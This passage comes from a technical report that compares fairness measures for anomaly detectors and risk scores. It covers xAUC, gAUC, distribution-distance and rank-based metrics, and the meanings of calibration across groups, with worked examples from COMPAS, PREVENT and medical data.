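In the COMPAS data, the gap is 0.083 by sAUROC and 0.125 by the mirror measure. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the main effect is that the model gives white reoffenders undue benefit of the doubt. An auditor who computed only sAUROC would find that Black non-reoffenders fare worse than white ones, but would miss the larger gap. Both Framingham gaps are about 0.03, roughly twice the standard error of a single entry, so they are much less certain.

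The COMPAS figures also show how pooling can make a problem look smaller. The model scores a white reoffender as riskier than a Black non-reoffender only 60% of the time, yet the sAUROC for Black defendants is 0.698. The figures imply that about 70% of the reoffenders in the comparison were Black, so most of the pairs behind that sAUROC contain two Black defendants. The model ranks those pairs correctly 74% of the time, which raises the sAUROC.

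### Counting every pair that involves the group

In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, proposed a measure that covers a group's normal cases and its anomalies together. Their group-level AUC, or gAUC, is the share of correctly ranked pairs among all pairs of an anomaly and a normal case in which at least one of the two belongs to the group:

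$$\mathrm{gAUC}(g) = P\!\left(S_i > S_j \mid i \text{ anomaly},\ j \text{ normal},\ i \in g \text{ or } j \in g\right).$$

They argue that a full set of xAUCs is hard to interpret when there are many groups. The gAUC gives one number per group. They say it does not distinguish between pairs in which the anomaly comes from the group and pairs in which the normal case does, and that this simplification makes the measure easier to interpret.

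Unfortunately, a shift affects those two kinds of pair in opposite directions. In the two-group example, A's gAUC covers three equally common kinds of pair: both members from A, an anomaly from A with a normal case from B, and the reverse. It comes to

$$\mathrm{gAUC}(A) = \frac{0.9214 + 0.7602 + 0.9831}{3} = 0.888.$$

B's own AUROC is also 0.9214, and its gAUC uses the same two mixed terms, so its gAUC is also 0.888. The drop from 0.921 shows a problem with the mixed pairs, but both groups look equally affected. With only two groups, gAUC can never show which one has the higher scores if their own AUROCs, sizes and base rates are equal.

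If the sizes or base rates differ, the two gAUCs do come apart, though not for a helpful reason. When the base rates are equal and a group makes up a share π of the population, pairs with both members in the group get a weight of π/(2 − π). This is 5% for a group with a tenth of the population and 82% for one with nine-tenths. The small group's gAUC therefore consists almost entirely of mixed pairs. The score distributions are the same in every row of this table:

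| Situation | gAUC of A | gAUC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes and base rates | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| B has 10% of the cases | 0.912 | 0.874 |
| A has 10% of the cases | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| Base rate 1% in A, 10% in B | 0.961 | 0.945 |
| Base rate 10% in A, 1% in B | 0.844 | 0.791 |

In the second and third rows, the smaller group has the lower gAUC, whichever way its scores have shifted. In the last two, the base rates determine which kind of mixed pair is more common, so both gAUCs are well above the groups' own AUROC of 0.921 in one row and well below it in the other. The base rates also affect sAUROC, but A still has the higher sAUROC in both rows because both groups are compared with the same anomalies.

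### The PREVENT results

Wang and colleagues tested the gAUC on PREVENT, an equation for estimating ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or stroke, using the health records of 166,088 US patients, 2,934 of whom developed the disease during follow-up. Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients had similar within-group AUCs, at 0.781 and 0.777, but their gAUCs were 0.710 and 0.785. Asian patients also had a gAUC of 0.710, compared with 0.790 for Black patients and 0.789 for white patients, although all three groups had within-group AUCs between 0.772 and 0.785.

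The within-group AUCs are again similar despite differences across groups, but the gAUCs don't show that PREVENT works worse for Hispanic patients. They made up 11% of the test set, so nearly all the pairs behind their gAUC of 0.710 are mixed. The xAUCs, which the paper also plots, are needed to tell whether their estimated risks are too high or too low compared with other patients'. For patients with public insurance, the gAUC was 0.825, far above their within-group AUC of 0.676. The equation may rank them well against other patients, or most of the mixed pairs may just have been easy to rank.

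A second analysis by Wang and colleagues makes the results harder to interpret. They computed a version for the timing of events, the gCI, based on the chance that the patient who falls ill earlier has the higher estimated risk. Hispanic patients had a higher gCI than non-Hispanic patients, at 0.841 against 0.775. The order also reversed for Asian patients, who had the highest gCI of the three racial groups, and publicly insured patients' gCI was below their within-group figure instead of above it. Such large reversals are surprising because fewer than 2% of patients had an event, so most pairs in either analysis match someone who fell ill with someone who did not. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as "related but not identical" but don't explain why they point in opposite directions.

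Wang and colleagues warn that the estimates are very uncertain for small groups and shouldn't replace an analysis of each subgroup's errors. They leave a fuller study of the measure's statistical behaviour, including how it responds to imbalanced data, to future work.

### A case for keeping the ordinary AUROC

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness measures and recommend comparing groups' own AUROCs. They call xAUC and sAUROC "inadvisable" for now, arguing that such extensions lack a clear motivation, enough implementation detail, and thorough clinical validation. Their literature search ended before the gAUC appeared.

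The complaint about validation is fair. The evidence for sAUROC in medicine comes largely from one team's work on chest X-rays, and no study described here shows that using it improved decisions for patients. The complaint about motivation is less convincing, because a shared threshold is a clear reason to compare normal cases from one group with anomalies from another. Groups A and B would be perfectly equal by the standard Matos and colleagues recommend.

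Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of model they have in mind. Clinical prediction models estimate probabilities, and Matos and colleagues also want each subgroup's predicted risks checked against actual outcomes. That check would reveal a shift like B's even if the AUROCs were equal. A reconstruction error is not an estimate of the probability of illness, so it can't be checked this way, and an anomaly detector could have equal AUROCs while the shift goes unnoticed.

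## Comparing score distributions without anomaly labels

An auditor can detect a shift in one group's scores without knowing which cases are anomalies. AUROC-type measures all need labelled anomalies, but in deployment these are few or unknown. A bank scores each payment immediately but may only learn weeks later which payments were fraudulent. Even when every anomaly is known, a group of 500 people with a base rate of 1% has only about five anomalies, so an AUROC of 0.92 for that group would have a standard error of about 0.08. The group's average score can be estimated from all 500 people, to within about 0.05 standard deviations.

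Several researchers therefore compare the distributions of all scores in each group, normal and anomalous together. If *F_g*(*t*) is the share of group *g* that scores *t* or less, the group's flag rate at a threshold of *t* is 1 − *F_g*(*t*) when scores don't tie. *Demographic parity* holds when the groups have the same flag rate. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) defines a stricter version that requires equal flag rates at every threshold, and therefore identical score distributions. The measures below differ mainly in how they quantify the difference between the groups' distributions.

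### Two detectors that tie at one threshold

A simple label-free measure is the fairness ratio, the lower group's flag rate divided by the higher group's at a chosen threshold. Zhang and Davidson use it because US employment regulators have a similar "80% rule", under which the ratio should be at least 0.8. But they note that setting the threshold correctly requires knowing how many anomalies there are, and the ratio can depend heavily on the threshold. *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* (Xiao, Tang and Fan, 2025) tested FairOD on US census records, with men and women as the groups. The ratio was 0.32 with the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training scores, and 0.81, enough to pass the 80% rule, at the 95th percentile.

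Zhang and Davidson illustrate a second problem with two invented detectors, A and B (not the groups A and B of this report's example), each of which scores 27 men and 27 women. At a threshold of 8, both detectors flag two people of one sex and six of the other, so both have a ratio of 0.33. Below the threshold, however, detector B's scores differ much more by sex. To capture this, Zhang and Davidson use the Wasserstein-1 or "earth mover's" distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For single numbers, it has a simple form:

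$$W(g,h) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left|F_g(t) - F_h(t)\right| dt.$$

When the groups are the same size, the auditor can calculate the distance between their score distributions by sorting each group's scores, matching highest with highest and so on down, and averaging the differences. In the eight-case example, the second group's scores were each 3 points higher, so the distance is 3. Zhang and Davidson report a distance of 1.37 for detector A. For detector B, they give 2.78 in the text and 2.87 in a figure caption. The correct figure is probably 2.78, because with whole-number scores and 27 people per group the distance must be a multiple of 1/27, and 75/27 rounds to 2.78 while no multiple rounds to 2.87.

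In the two-group example, B's distribution is A's shifted up by one point, so the distance between them is 1.0. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead compares a group with the whole population. That would halve the distance to 0.5, because B is half of the population. If B made up 90% of the population, its distance from the whole would be 0.1.

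### Areas between the curves

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, make a similar case for supervised classifiers that output probabilities. They propose two measures, the area between the groups' density curves (ABPC) and the area between their cumulative curves (ABCC):

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \int_0^1 \left|f_g(t) - f_h(t)\right| dt, \qquad \mathrm{ABCC} = \int_0^1 \left|F_g(t) - F_h(t)\right| dt.$$

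ABCC is Zhang and Davidson's distance applied to scores between 0 and 1. At any threshold *t*, the gap between the cumulative curves equals the gap in flag rates, so ABCC is the average flag-rate gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Han and colleagues give two small examples of differences that simpler measures miss. In the first, a group of five has predictions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and a group of six has 0.5 for everyone. Both averages are 0.5, but ABCC is 0.16. In the second, one group has predictions of 0.35 and 0.55, and the other has 0.45 and 0.65. The flag rates are equal at a threshold of 0.5 but differ by 0.5 at a threshold of 0.6 (the paper says 0.67), and ABCC is 0.10. Han and colleagues also prove that the gap between the groups' averages cannot exceed the average flag-rate gap (ABCC). A developer who trains a model only to equalise the averages may therefore leave a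 larger difference. This happened when the researchers trained a network on US employment data with a penalty on the difference in averages between men and women. The averages were almost equal, but the density curves still differed.

ABPC measures how little the distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they don't overlap at all. In the two-group example, it is 0.76 if 1% of each group are anomalies. Once the distributions no longer overlap, moving them further apart increases ABCC but not ABPC. ABPC also requires an estimate of each density curve, and the amount of smoothing affects the result, whereas ABCC can use the raw scores.

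Neither area shows which group scores higher, and sampling error makes both areas positive even when the groups have identical score distributions. If each group had 100 people with scores drawn from the same normal distribution, ABCC computed over the whole score range would average about 0.18 standard deviations. An auditor can estimate how large either area would be from sampling error alone by repeatedly shuffling the group labels and recomputing it.

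### Who is among the highest scores

Few users would flag half the population, so a difference in the middle of the distribution may never affect anyone. Song, Li and Liu (2021), in *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection*, look only at the top. Their measure, F_Rank, compares each group's share *d_r* of the top *r*% of scores with its share *d* of the whole data set:

$$F_{\mathrm{Rank}} = \max_{r \in \{5,6,\ldots,20\}} \sum_g d_r(g)\,\log\frac{d_r(g)}{d(g)}.$$

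The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the shares match. In the two-group example with a base rate of 1%, B makes up 88% of the top 5% of scores and 81% of the top 20%. With natural logarithms, the divergences are 0.33 and 0.21, so F_Rank is 0.33.

Song and colleagues also report the AUROC gap. On the census records, grouped by race, FairOD and a statistical detector called COPOD have almost the same AUROC gap (0.059 and 0.058) but very different F_Rank values (0.001 and 0.662). The detectors would look equally fair to someone comparing within-group AUROCs, although COPOD's highest scores were distributed very unevenly across the groups.

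F_Rank is less sensitive to a small group being missing from the top ranks than to it being overrepresented there. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the divergence at the top 5% is 2.30 if the group fills every place but only 0.11 if it fills none, even though the detector would then miss all of the group's anomalies at that threshold. Small samples are also a problem. One of the data sets has 704 people, so the top 5% is 35 people, and chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.014. On that data set, F_Rank is 0.011 for DCFOD, Song and colleagues' own detector, and 0.006 for isolation forest, a difference too small to mean much.

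### Changing the units of the score

Zhang and Davidson suggest using their distance to choose between detectors. But the distance is in the units of the score, which are arbitrary. Multiplying all scores in the two-group example by 10 raises the distance from 1.0 to 10 but leaves every AUROC, xAUC and sAUROC unchanged.

Other increasing transformations have less predictable effects. Zhang and Davidson, for instance, square the distance that Deep SVDD uses as its score. Suppose one group has three people at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another has three at 2, 3 and 4. The groups' distributions are 1 apart if the score is the distance and 5 apart if it is the squared distance. Dividing by the standard deviation of all scores would correct for a change of units, but not for squaring. Han and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they work with probabilities, which have a fixed scale.

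The remedy is to rank all cases together, divide each rank by the total number of cases and measure the area between the cumulative curves of these ranks. Any strictly increasing transformation of all the scores leaves the ranks alone. The table gives the results for the two-group example with a base rate of 1%:

| Measure | Original scores | Scores × 10 | Pooled ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution distance (area between cumulative curves) | 1.0 | 10 | 0.26 |
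| ABPC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| F_Rank | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Each group's own AUROC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.921 |

Xiao and colleagues reach the rank-based version by a different route. Their Average Demographic Parity Difference (ADPD) uses each of the *n* scores in the sample as a threshold and averages the flag-rate gaps:

$$\mathrm{ADPD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|P(S > t_k \mid g) - P(S > t_k \mid h)\right|.$$

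Moving from one score to the next changes the pooled rank by 1/*n*, so this average is the area between the two groups' cumulative curves of the ranks. If one group has the higher flag rate at every threshold, ADPD is also the probability that a random member of that group outscores a random member of the other, minus one half. In the example, a random member of B outscores a random member of A 76% of the time, so ADPD is 0.26.

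For scores without ties, ADPD can't exceed 0.5, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as ranging from 0 to 1. It reaches 0.5 when the groups' scores don't overlap at all, so an ADPD of 0.25 is halfway to complete separation.

### Equal flag rates and unequal base rates

The main objection to all these measures is that equal flag rates are the wrong target when one group really has more anomalies. Suppose normal cases have an average score of 0 and anomalies an average of 2 in both groups, but anomalies make up 1% of A and 10% of B. At a shared threshold of 2, both groups have an FPR of 2.3% and a TPR of 50%, but the flag rates are 2.8% in A and 7.0% in B, and the distribution distance is 0.18. Lowering B's flag rate to A's would mean raising B's threshold to about 2.7, and the detector would then catch only 24% of B's anomalies.

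A detector can also flag groups at equal rates but detect anomalies in them at different rates. Song and colleagues describe a detector that flags 5% of each group but has a TPR of 10% in one group and 5% in the other, which is no better than flagging people at random.

One partial remedy is *conditional* demographic parity, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes as comparing groups after fixing one or more attributes. For example, a hospital could compare women and men of the same age. This helps if age explains why one group is sicker, but the hospital needs outside knowledge to tell whether it does.

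The objection also matters less when anomalies are rare. A group's flag rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} + p\,(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}),$$

where *p* is the base rate, so the flag rate can't differ from the FPR by more than *p*. If the base rates are 1% and 2%, and the detector flags anomalies at least as often as normal cases, the gap in flag rates is within 2 percentage points of the gap in FPR. That is a small error if the flag rates are 10% and 30%. It is a serious one if the user flags only the top 1% of cases.

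An auditor with a set of cases known to be normal can avoid the problem, still without labelled anomalies, by computing the same measures on those cases alone. The measures then test whether the groups have equal FPRs at every threshold, whatever their base rates.

### What normal training data can guarantee

Developers who train only on normal data have a similar reason to concentrate on the FPR. Xiao and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, it is the only usual error or flag rate that these developers can equalize across groups, unless the detector flags everyone or no one. The TPR depends entirely on anomalies, which the training data lack, and the flag rate depends partly on them. Equal FPRs on the training data will carry over to new cases only if the training data represent each group well.

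To say anything about anomalies, Xiao and colleagues add three assumptions:

- **Learnable abnormality:** some function correctly measures how abnormal each case is, and gives normal cases lower values than anomalies.
- **Transferable fairness:** the gap in flag rates among unseen anomalies is at most a small constant times the gap among normal training cases.
- **Generalizable parity:** the same kind of limit holds for all unseen cases, normal and anomalous together.

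They find these plausible because anomalies often develop gradually from normal cases, as when a bearing slowly deforms. But the last two assumptions are strong. If the gap between groups is zero for normal cases, any constant times that gap is also zero, so the detector must also treat the groups' anomalies equally. This fails in the earlier example where both groups' normal cases have the same scores but B's anomalies score lower, because the FPRs are equal at every threshold and the TPRs are not. The example with base rates of 1% and 10% violates generalizable parity, because the flag rates differ although the FPRs don't. Generalizable parity therefore excludes the situation in which critics object to equal flag rates.

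Xiao and colleagues' method, Im-FairAD, trains a network to map the normal cases of every group onto the same compact, bell-shaped distribution. (It is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' FairAD.) A second network reconstructs the original data, which helps keep the first from discarding useful information. The anomaly score is a case's distance from the centre of this distribution, so if the mapping works perfectly, normal cases have the same score distribution in every group. A variant, Ex-FairAD, maps all the data together onto the bell-shaped distribution and penalises the distance between the groups' score distributions.

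The table gives results for the census records, with women and men as the groups and incomes above $50,000 as the anomalies. The balanced training set has 6,000 people of each sex, and the skewed one has 8,000 men and 2,000 women. CFAD is a detector trained to give each person the same result it would give if their sex were different.

| Method | AUROC, balanced | ADPD, normal cases, balanced | ADPD, all cases, balanced | ADPD, all cases, skewed |
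|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.58 | 0.265 | 0.256 | 0.253 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.60 | 0.071 | 0.074 | 0.173 |
| FairOD | 0.71 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.144 |
| Deep Fair SVDD | 0.62 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| CFAD | 0.67 | 0.061 | 0.147 | 0.304 |
| Ex-FairAD | 0.73 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Im-FairAD | 0.72 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

LOF's ADPD is about the same as in the two-group example, where B's scores are one standard deviation higher. Both new methods have a low ADPD and the best AUROCs, and skewing the training data hardly affects them. In eight of ten comparisons across four data sets, the three existing fair methods have a higher ADPD on all cases with the skewed data. But on the celebrity photographs, Im-FairAD's AUROC with balanced data is 0.58, compared with 0.63 for ordinary Deep SVDD.

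Xiao and colleagues take their methods' low ADPD among anomalies as evidence that fairness transfers from normal cases. CFAD's results on the census records are evidence against this. Its ADPD was 0.061 for normal cases and 0.147 for all cases, so it was probably much higher among anomalies. Whether fairness transfers seems to depend on the detector as well as the data.

A useless detector can also easily have a low ADPD, because random scores have the same distribution in every group. On a set of Taiwanese credit records, a pipeline that removes group information and then applies Deep SVDD had an ADPD of 0.010, compared with 0.020 for Im-FairAD. But the pipeline's AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.64 for Im-FairAD.

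Some of the test sets are too small to show slight unfairness. The *Titanic* test set has 30 normal cases of each sex, so chance alone would give an average ADPD of about 0.08. Im-FairAD's 0.071 is therefore consistent with identical distributions, but also with a modest gap. CFAD's 0.268 is too large to be due to chance.

In all six data sets, Xiao and colleagues gave both groups the same share of anomalies in the test set, about half. Their results therefore don't show how ADPD on all cases behaves when base rates differ. A detector with equal error rates in both groups would then have an ADPD above zero on all cases, but zero on normal cases alone.

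## Three meanings of comparable scores

Researchers call scores "calibrated across groups" when a given score means the same thing in every group, but they differ on what it should mean. A score could show how likely a case is to be an anomaly, how unusual the case is among normal cases, or how strongly the score points towards an anomaly. Scores can be comparable in one of these ways and far from comparable in another.

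### Probability, rarity and evidence

*Equal probability* holds when people with the same score are equally likely to be anomalies, whichever group they belong to. For every score *s* and any two groups *g* and *h*,

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid S = s,\, g) = P(\text{anomaly} \mid S = s,\, h).$$

Statisticians also call this *sufficiency*. Strict calibration also requires the score to equal the probability of an anomaly, so that 10% of cases scoring 0.10 are anomalies. A reconstruction error can meet only sufficiency. To check either condition, an auditor needs labelled anomalies and normal cases from each group, in their real proportions.

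*Equal rarity* holds when a given score is equally unusual among the normal cases of each group:

$$P(S \ge s \mid \text{normal},\, g) = P(S \ge s \mid \text{normal},\, h).$$

Each side of this equation is a *placement value*, the share of a group's normal cases that score at least *s*. Smith, Christodouleas and Hwang (2019), in *Understanding the predictive value of continuous markers for censored survival data*, liken it to the percentiles doctors use for infants' height and weight. The placement value is also the group's false positive rate at a threshold of *s*, so equal rarity means equal false positive rates at every shared threshold. Checking for equal rarity requires normal cases from each group but no anomalies.

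*Equal evidence* holds when a given score has the same likelihood ratio in each group. The likelihood ratio compares how common the score is among anomalies with how common it is among normal cases:

$$\mathrm{LR}_g(s) = \frac{f(s \mid \text{anomaly},\, g)}{f(s \mid \text{normal},\, g)}.$$

"Calibration" has this meaning in speaker recognition, where a system scores whether two recordings come from the same person. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) notes its use in forensic reports. It suits a court because the expert can state how strong the voice evidence is without saying how likely the suspect's guilt was beforehand. An auditor again needs labelled anomalies and normal cases from each group, but their proportions don't matter. As Smith and colleagues explain, researchers can estimate likelihood ratios from case-control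 data, in which they choose how many people with and without the disease to include.

Bayes' theorem connects evidence and probability. If *p* is a group's base rate,

$$\frac{P(\text{anomaly} \mid s)}{P(\text{normal} \mid s)} = \mathrm{LR}(s) \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the base rates are equal, equal evidence and equal probability are therefore the same condition.

### The two-group example again

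In group A, normal cases average 0 and anomalies 2, with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives a likelihood ratio of *e*^(2*s* − 2). In group B, where both averages are one point higher, it is *e*^(2*s* − 4). The table shows what a score of 2 means in each group:

| | Placement value | Likelihood ratio | Probability, base rate 1% in both | Probability, 1% in A and 10% in B |
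|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in A | 2.3% | 7.4 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 in B, original scores | 15.9% | 1.0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 2 in B, after subtracting 1 | 2.3% | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% |

If the base rates are equal, subtracting 1 from B's scores makes scores comparable across groups in all three senses.

If the base rates are 1% in A and 10% in B, the same correction still gives equal rarity and equal evidence, but it makes the probabilities much less equal. They were already quite close before the correction, since a score of 2 meant a 6.9% chance of an anomaly in A and a 10% chance in B.

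To get equal probability exactly, we can convert every score to the logarithm of its odds. This keeps the same order as the probabilities, so every AUROC and xAUC is the same for both. With B's corrected scores,

$$\text{log odds} = \begin{cases} 2s - 2 + \log(1/99) = 2s - 6.60 & \text{in A},\\ 2s - 2 + \log(1/9) = 2s - 4.20 & \text{in B}. \end{cases}$$

B's normal cases now average 2.40 more than A's, and so do its anomalies. Doubling the scores also doubled their standard deviation to 2, so the shift is 2.40/2, or 1.20 standard deviations. It's larger than the shift of 1 in the original scores. Anomalies still average 2 standard deviations above normal cases in each group, which leaves both within-group AUROCs at 0.921. The mixed pairs give

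$$\mathrm{xAUC}(A,B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2 - 1.20}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.714, \qquad \mathrm{xAUC}(B,A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2 + 1.20}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.988.$$

Perfectly calibrated probabilities can thus have a wider xAUC gap than the raw scores, whose xAUCs were 0.760 and 0.983. Requiring a gap of zero in effect rejects equal probability as the meaning of comparable scores. Calibrated scores can also have a gap in real data, as with the risk score that Kallus and Zhou trained on the COMPAS data, which was calibrated in each group and had an xAUC gap of 0.21.

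*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that auditors can compare a measure between groups only if base rates leave it largely unaffected. xAUC meets this requirement as long as the scores stay fixed. But converting scores to probabilities makes the scores depend on base rates, so xAUC then depends on them too.

Scores can also have equal rarity without equal evidence, or the reverse, even when base rates are equal. In the version of the example where B's anomalies average only 2, subtracting 1 from B's scores gives its normal cases an average of 0 and its anomalies an average of 1. The normal cases now match A's, so equal rarity holds. But a corrected score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 55 in A and only 12 in B, because high scores are less typical of B's anomalies. Converting the scores to likelihood ratios makes the evidence equal, but equal rarity no longer holds.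 If the user flags every case with a likelihood ratio above 1, the FPR is 16% in A and 31% in B.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Equal probability conflicts with equal evidence whenever base rates differ, because multiplying the same likelihood ratio by different prior odds gives different posterior odds. It also conflicts with equal rarity, unless some scores occur only among anomalies. van Leeuwen and Brümmer point out that the likelihood ratio must average exactly 1 over normal cases. The odds of being an anomaly, averaged over a group's normal cases, therefore equal the group's prior odds, which are 1/99 in A and 1/9 in B. If both groups' normal cases had the same score distribution, and each score carried the same odds in both groups, these averages would have to be equal.

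Equal rarity and equal evidence are compatible, as B's corrected scores show. Together they give each group the same score distribution for normal cases and the same one for anomalies, a condition known as *separation*. The best-known impossibility theorem concerns a weaker version of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider scores meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

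- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a share *v* of the people who score *v* are positive cases, here anomalies.
- **Balance for the negative class:** normal cases have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** anomalies have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available features allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of normal cases and *y* that of anomalies. Calibration makes a group's total score equal to its number of anomalies, so

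$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

For base rates of 1% and 10%, this becomes 99*x* = 1 − *y* and 9*x* = 1 − *y*. Balance requires the same *x* and *y* in both equations, and the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. In the example, the calibrated probabilities for normal cases average 0.8% in A and 5.9% in B, and those for anomalies average 16% in A and 47% in B.

The theorem applies to human judgement as well as algorithms. It also holds approximately, so scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but don't guarantee it. If the detector separates one group's anomalies less well, calibrated scores will still give those anomalies a lower average.

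Alexandra Chouldechova's theorem, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, concerns flags at a particular threshold. It uses the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that really are anomalies, and follows from an identity that holds in any group:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}.$$

If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and the same TPR unless the detector raises no false alarms or catches no anomalies. For example, if the base rate is 1% in group A and 10% in group B, and the two groups have equal PPVs and TPRs, B's FPR would have to be exactly 11 times A's.

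Calibrated scores can have different PPVs across groups at the same threshold, as Chouldechova also notes. Suppose a hospital refers everyone whose calibrated probability is at least 10%. The FPR is 1.4% in A and 15.9% in B, and the TPR is 42% in A and 84% in B. The PPV is 23% in A and 37% in B, because more of B's flagged patients have probabilities well above 10%.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how much unfairness has to go somewhere. They assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. They then show that miscalibration between groups plus the two kinds of imbalance, suitably weighted, equals

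$$\text{mean squared error} \times \big[P(B \mid \text{anomaly}) - P(B \mid \text{normal})\big].$$

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.031. B supplies 91% of the anomalies and 48% of the normal cases, so the total unfairness is about 0.013. The scores are calibrated in each group, so all of this unfairness is imbalance, and about nine-tenths of it falls on normal cases because they are much more common. A developer who keeps the mean squared error the same can only move unfairness from one kind to another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. But the total is net, so unfairness to one group in one respect can cancel unfairness to the other group in another.

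Neither theorem depends much on the exact choice of criteria. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the dispute to educational and employment tests in the 1960s and restates the result for separation, sufficiency and *independence*. Independence requires the distribution of all scores to be the same in each group, as do the label-free measures in the previous section. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

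They also prove that passing a finite list of criteria can never certify fairness, because some further criterion will fail whenever the groups' data differ at all. Under this theorem, any difference counts as possible unfairness. But men's and women's chest X-rays differ in many ways that harm nobody, so failing a criterion doesn't necessarily mean that patients are harmed.

### Gaps that the best possible predictor would have

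Better modelling won't remove these conflicts. Pfohl and colleagues study Bayes-optimal predictors, which return the true probability of the outcome given the features they use. They ask which fairness conditions such a predictor is guaranteed to meet, depending on how the groups differ:

| What differs between groups | Best predictor without group membership | Best predictor with group membership |
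|---|---|---|
| The mix of features (covariate shift) | Equal probability | Equal probability |
| The risk for people with the same features (outcome shift) | Neither | Equal probability |
| Only the base rate (label shift) | Separation | Equal probability |
| How positive or negative cases look (presentation shift) | Neither | Equal probability |

The two-group example with B's scores corrected is a case of label shift. A predictor that uses the corrected score but not the group has to use the overall base rate of 5.5%, so it gives every case that scores 2 a 30% chance of being an anomaly. Its error rates are equal across the groups, but the true chances at that score are 6.9% in A and 45% in B. A predictor that also uses the group gives the correct probability in each group but has unequal error rates.

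Even the best predictor doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups on every measure in any of these settings. An auditor who finds a gap therefore needs to know its cause, and can't learn it from the scores alone. The auditor needs to know whether the features lead to the outcome, as schooling leads to income, or the outcome produces the features, as a tumour produces a shadow on a scan. The auditor also needs to know whether the disease looks the same in both groups, whether healthy people do, and how people got into the data. If doctors scanned women only when they were seriously ill, an audit could find a gap that wouldn't exist among patients in general, or miss one that would.

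Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to test such explanations. The auditor reweights the whole population to have the same mix of features as one group, then compares the predictor's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. If the gap disappears, the mix of features can account for it. The auditor can also match the mix of true labels, which should remove the gap under label shift if the predictor doesn't use group membership. On US census data, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when predicting income, but generally not when predicting who had public health insurance.

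A bad predictor can pass this test, which matters for anomaly detectors. Under covariate shift, any predictor that ignores group membership will perform equally well on people with the same features, even if it performs terribly on features that are common only in one group. Suppose an autoencoder was trained on few X-rays from older patients and reconstructs them badly. Matching on the features of those X-rays could make the gap vanish and suggest that age explains it, when the training data caused it.

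### Melanoma detection

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration alongside AUROC for ADAE, a supervised classifier that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in skin photographs. On 10,982 competition images, its AUROC was 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men. It was 0.942 for patients under 50 and 0.951 for older patients. Differences between the sexes within each age band were not statistically significant.

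The calibration test was less reassuring, rejecting perfect calibration both on the competition images and on 603 images from a New York cancer centre. The test uses additional models to predict where the classifier's risk estimates are wrong, then checks those predictions on held-out cases. Apart from the risk estimate itself, age was the feature most strongly tied to the errors. The test allowed no tolerance for small errors, so it doesn't show that the miscalibration was large enough to affect patients.

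Judging by their error counts, age may have mattered partly because melanoma was more common in the older patients' images. At the threshold that catches 95% of all melanomas, ADAE caught about 94% in each age band and wrongly flagged 31% of the other lesions in younger patients and 28% in older ones. But melanomas made up 1.3% of the younger patients' images and 3.4% of the older patients', so a flag was correct about 4% of the time for younger patients and 10% for older ones. When base rates differ this much, scores with similar error rates in both groups at every threshold can't also correspond to the same probability of melanoma in both.

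### Same risk or same error rates

People who favor calibrated probabilities argue that a decision should depend on the risk. In the example with base rates of 1% and 10%, equal error rates require the same threshold on the corrected scores. With a threshold of 2, the hospital would refer a patient from A with a 7% chance of disease and send home a patient from B with a 44% chance, which is hard to defend to the patient from B. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if the same score means different risks in different groups, anyone who uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. Kallus and Zhou note that some researchers recommend leaving calibrated scores unadjusted so that human experts get as much information as possible.

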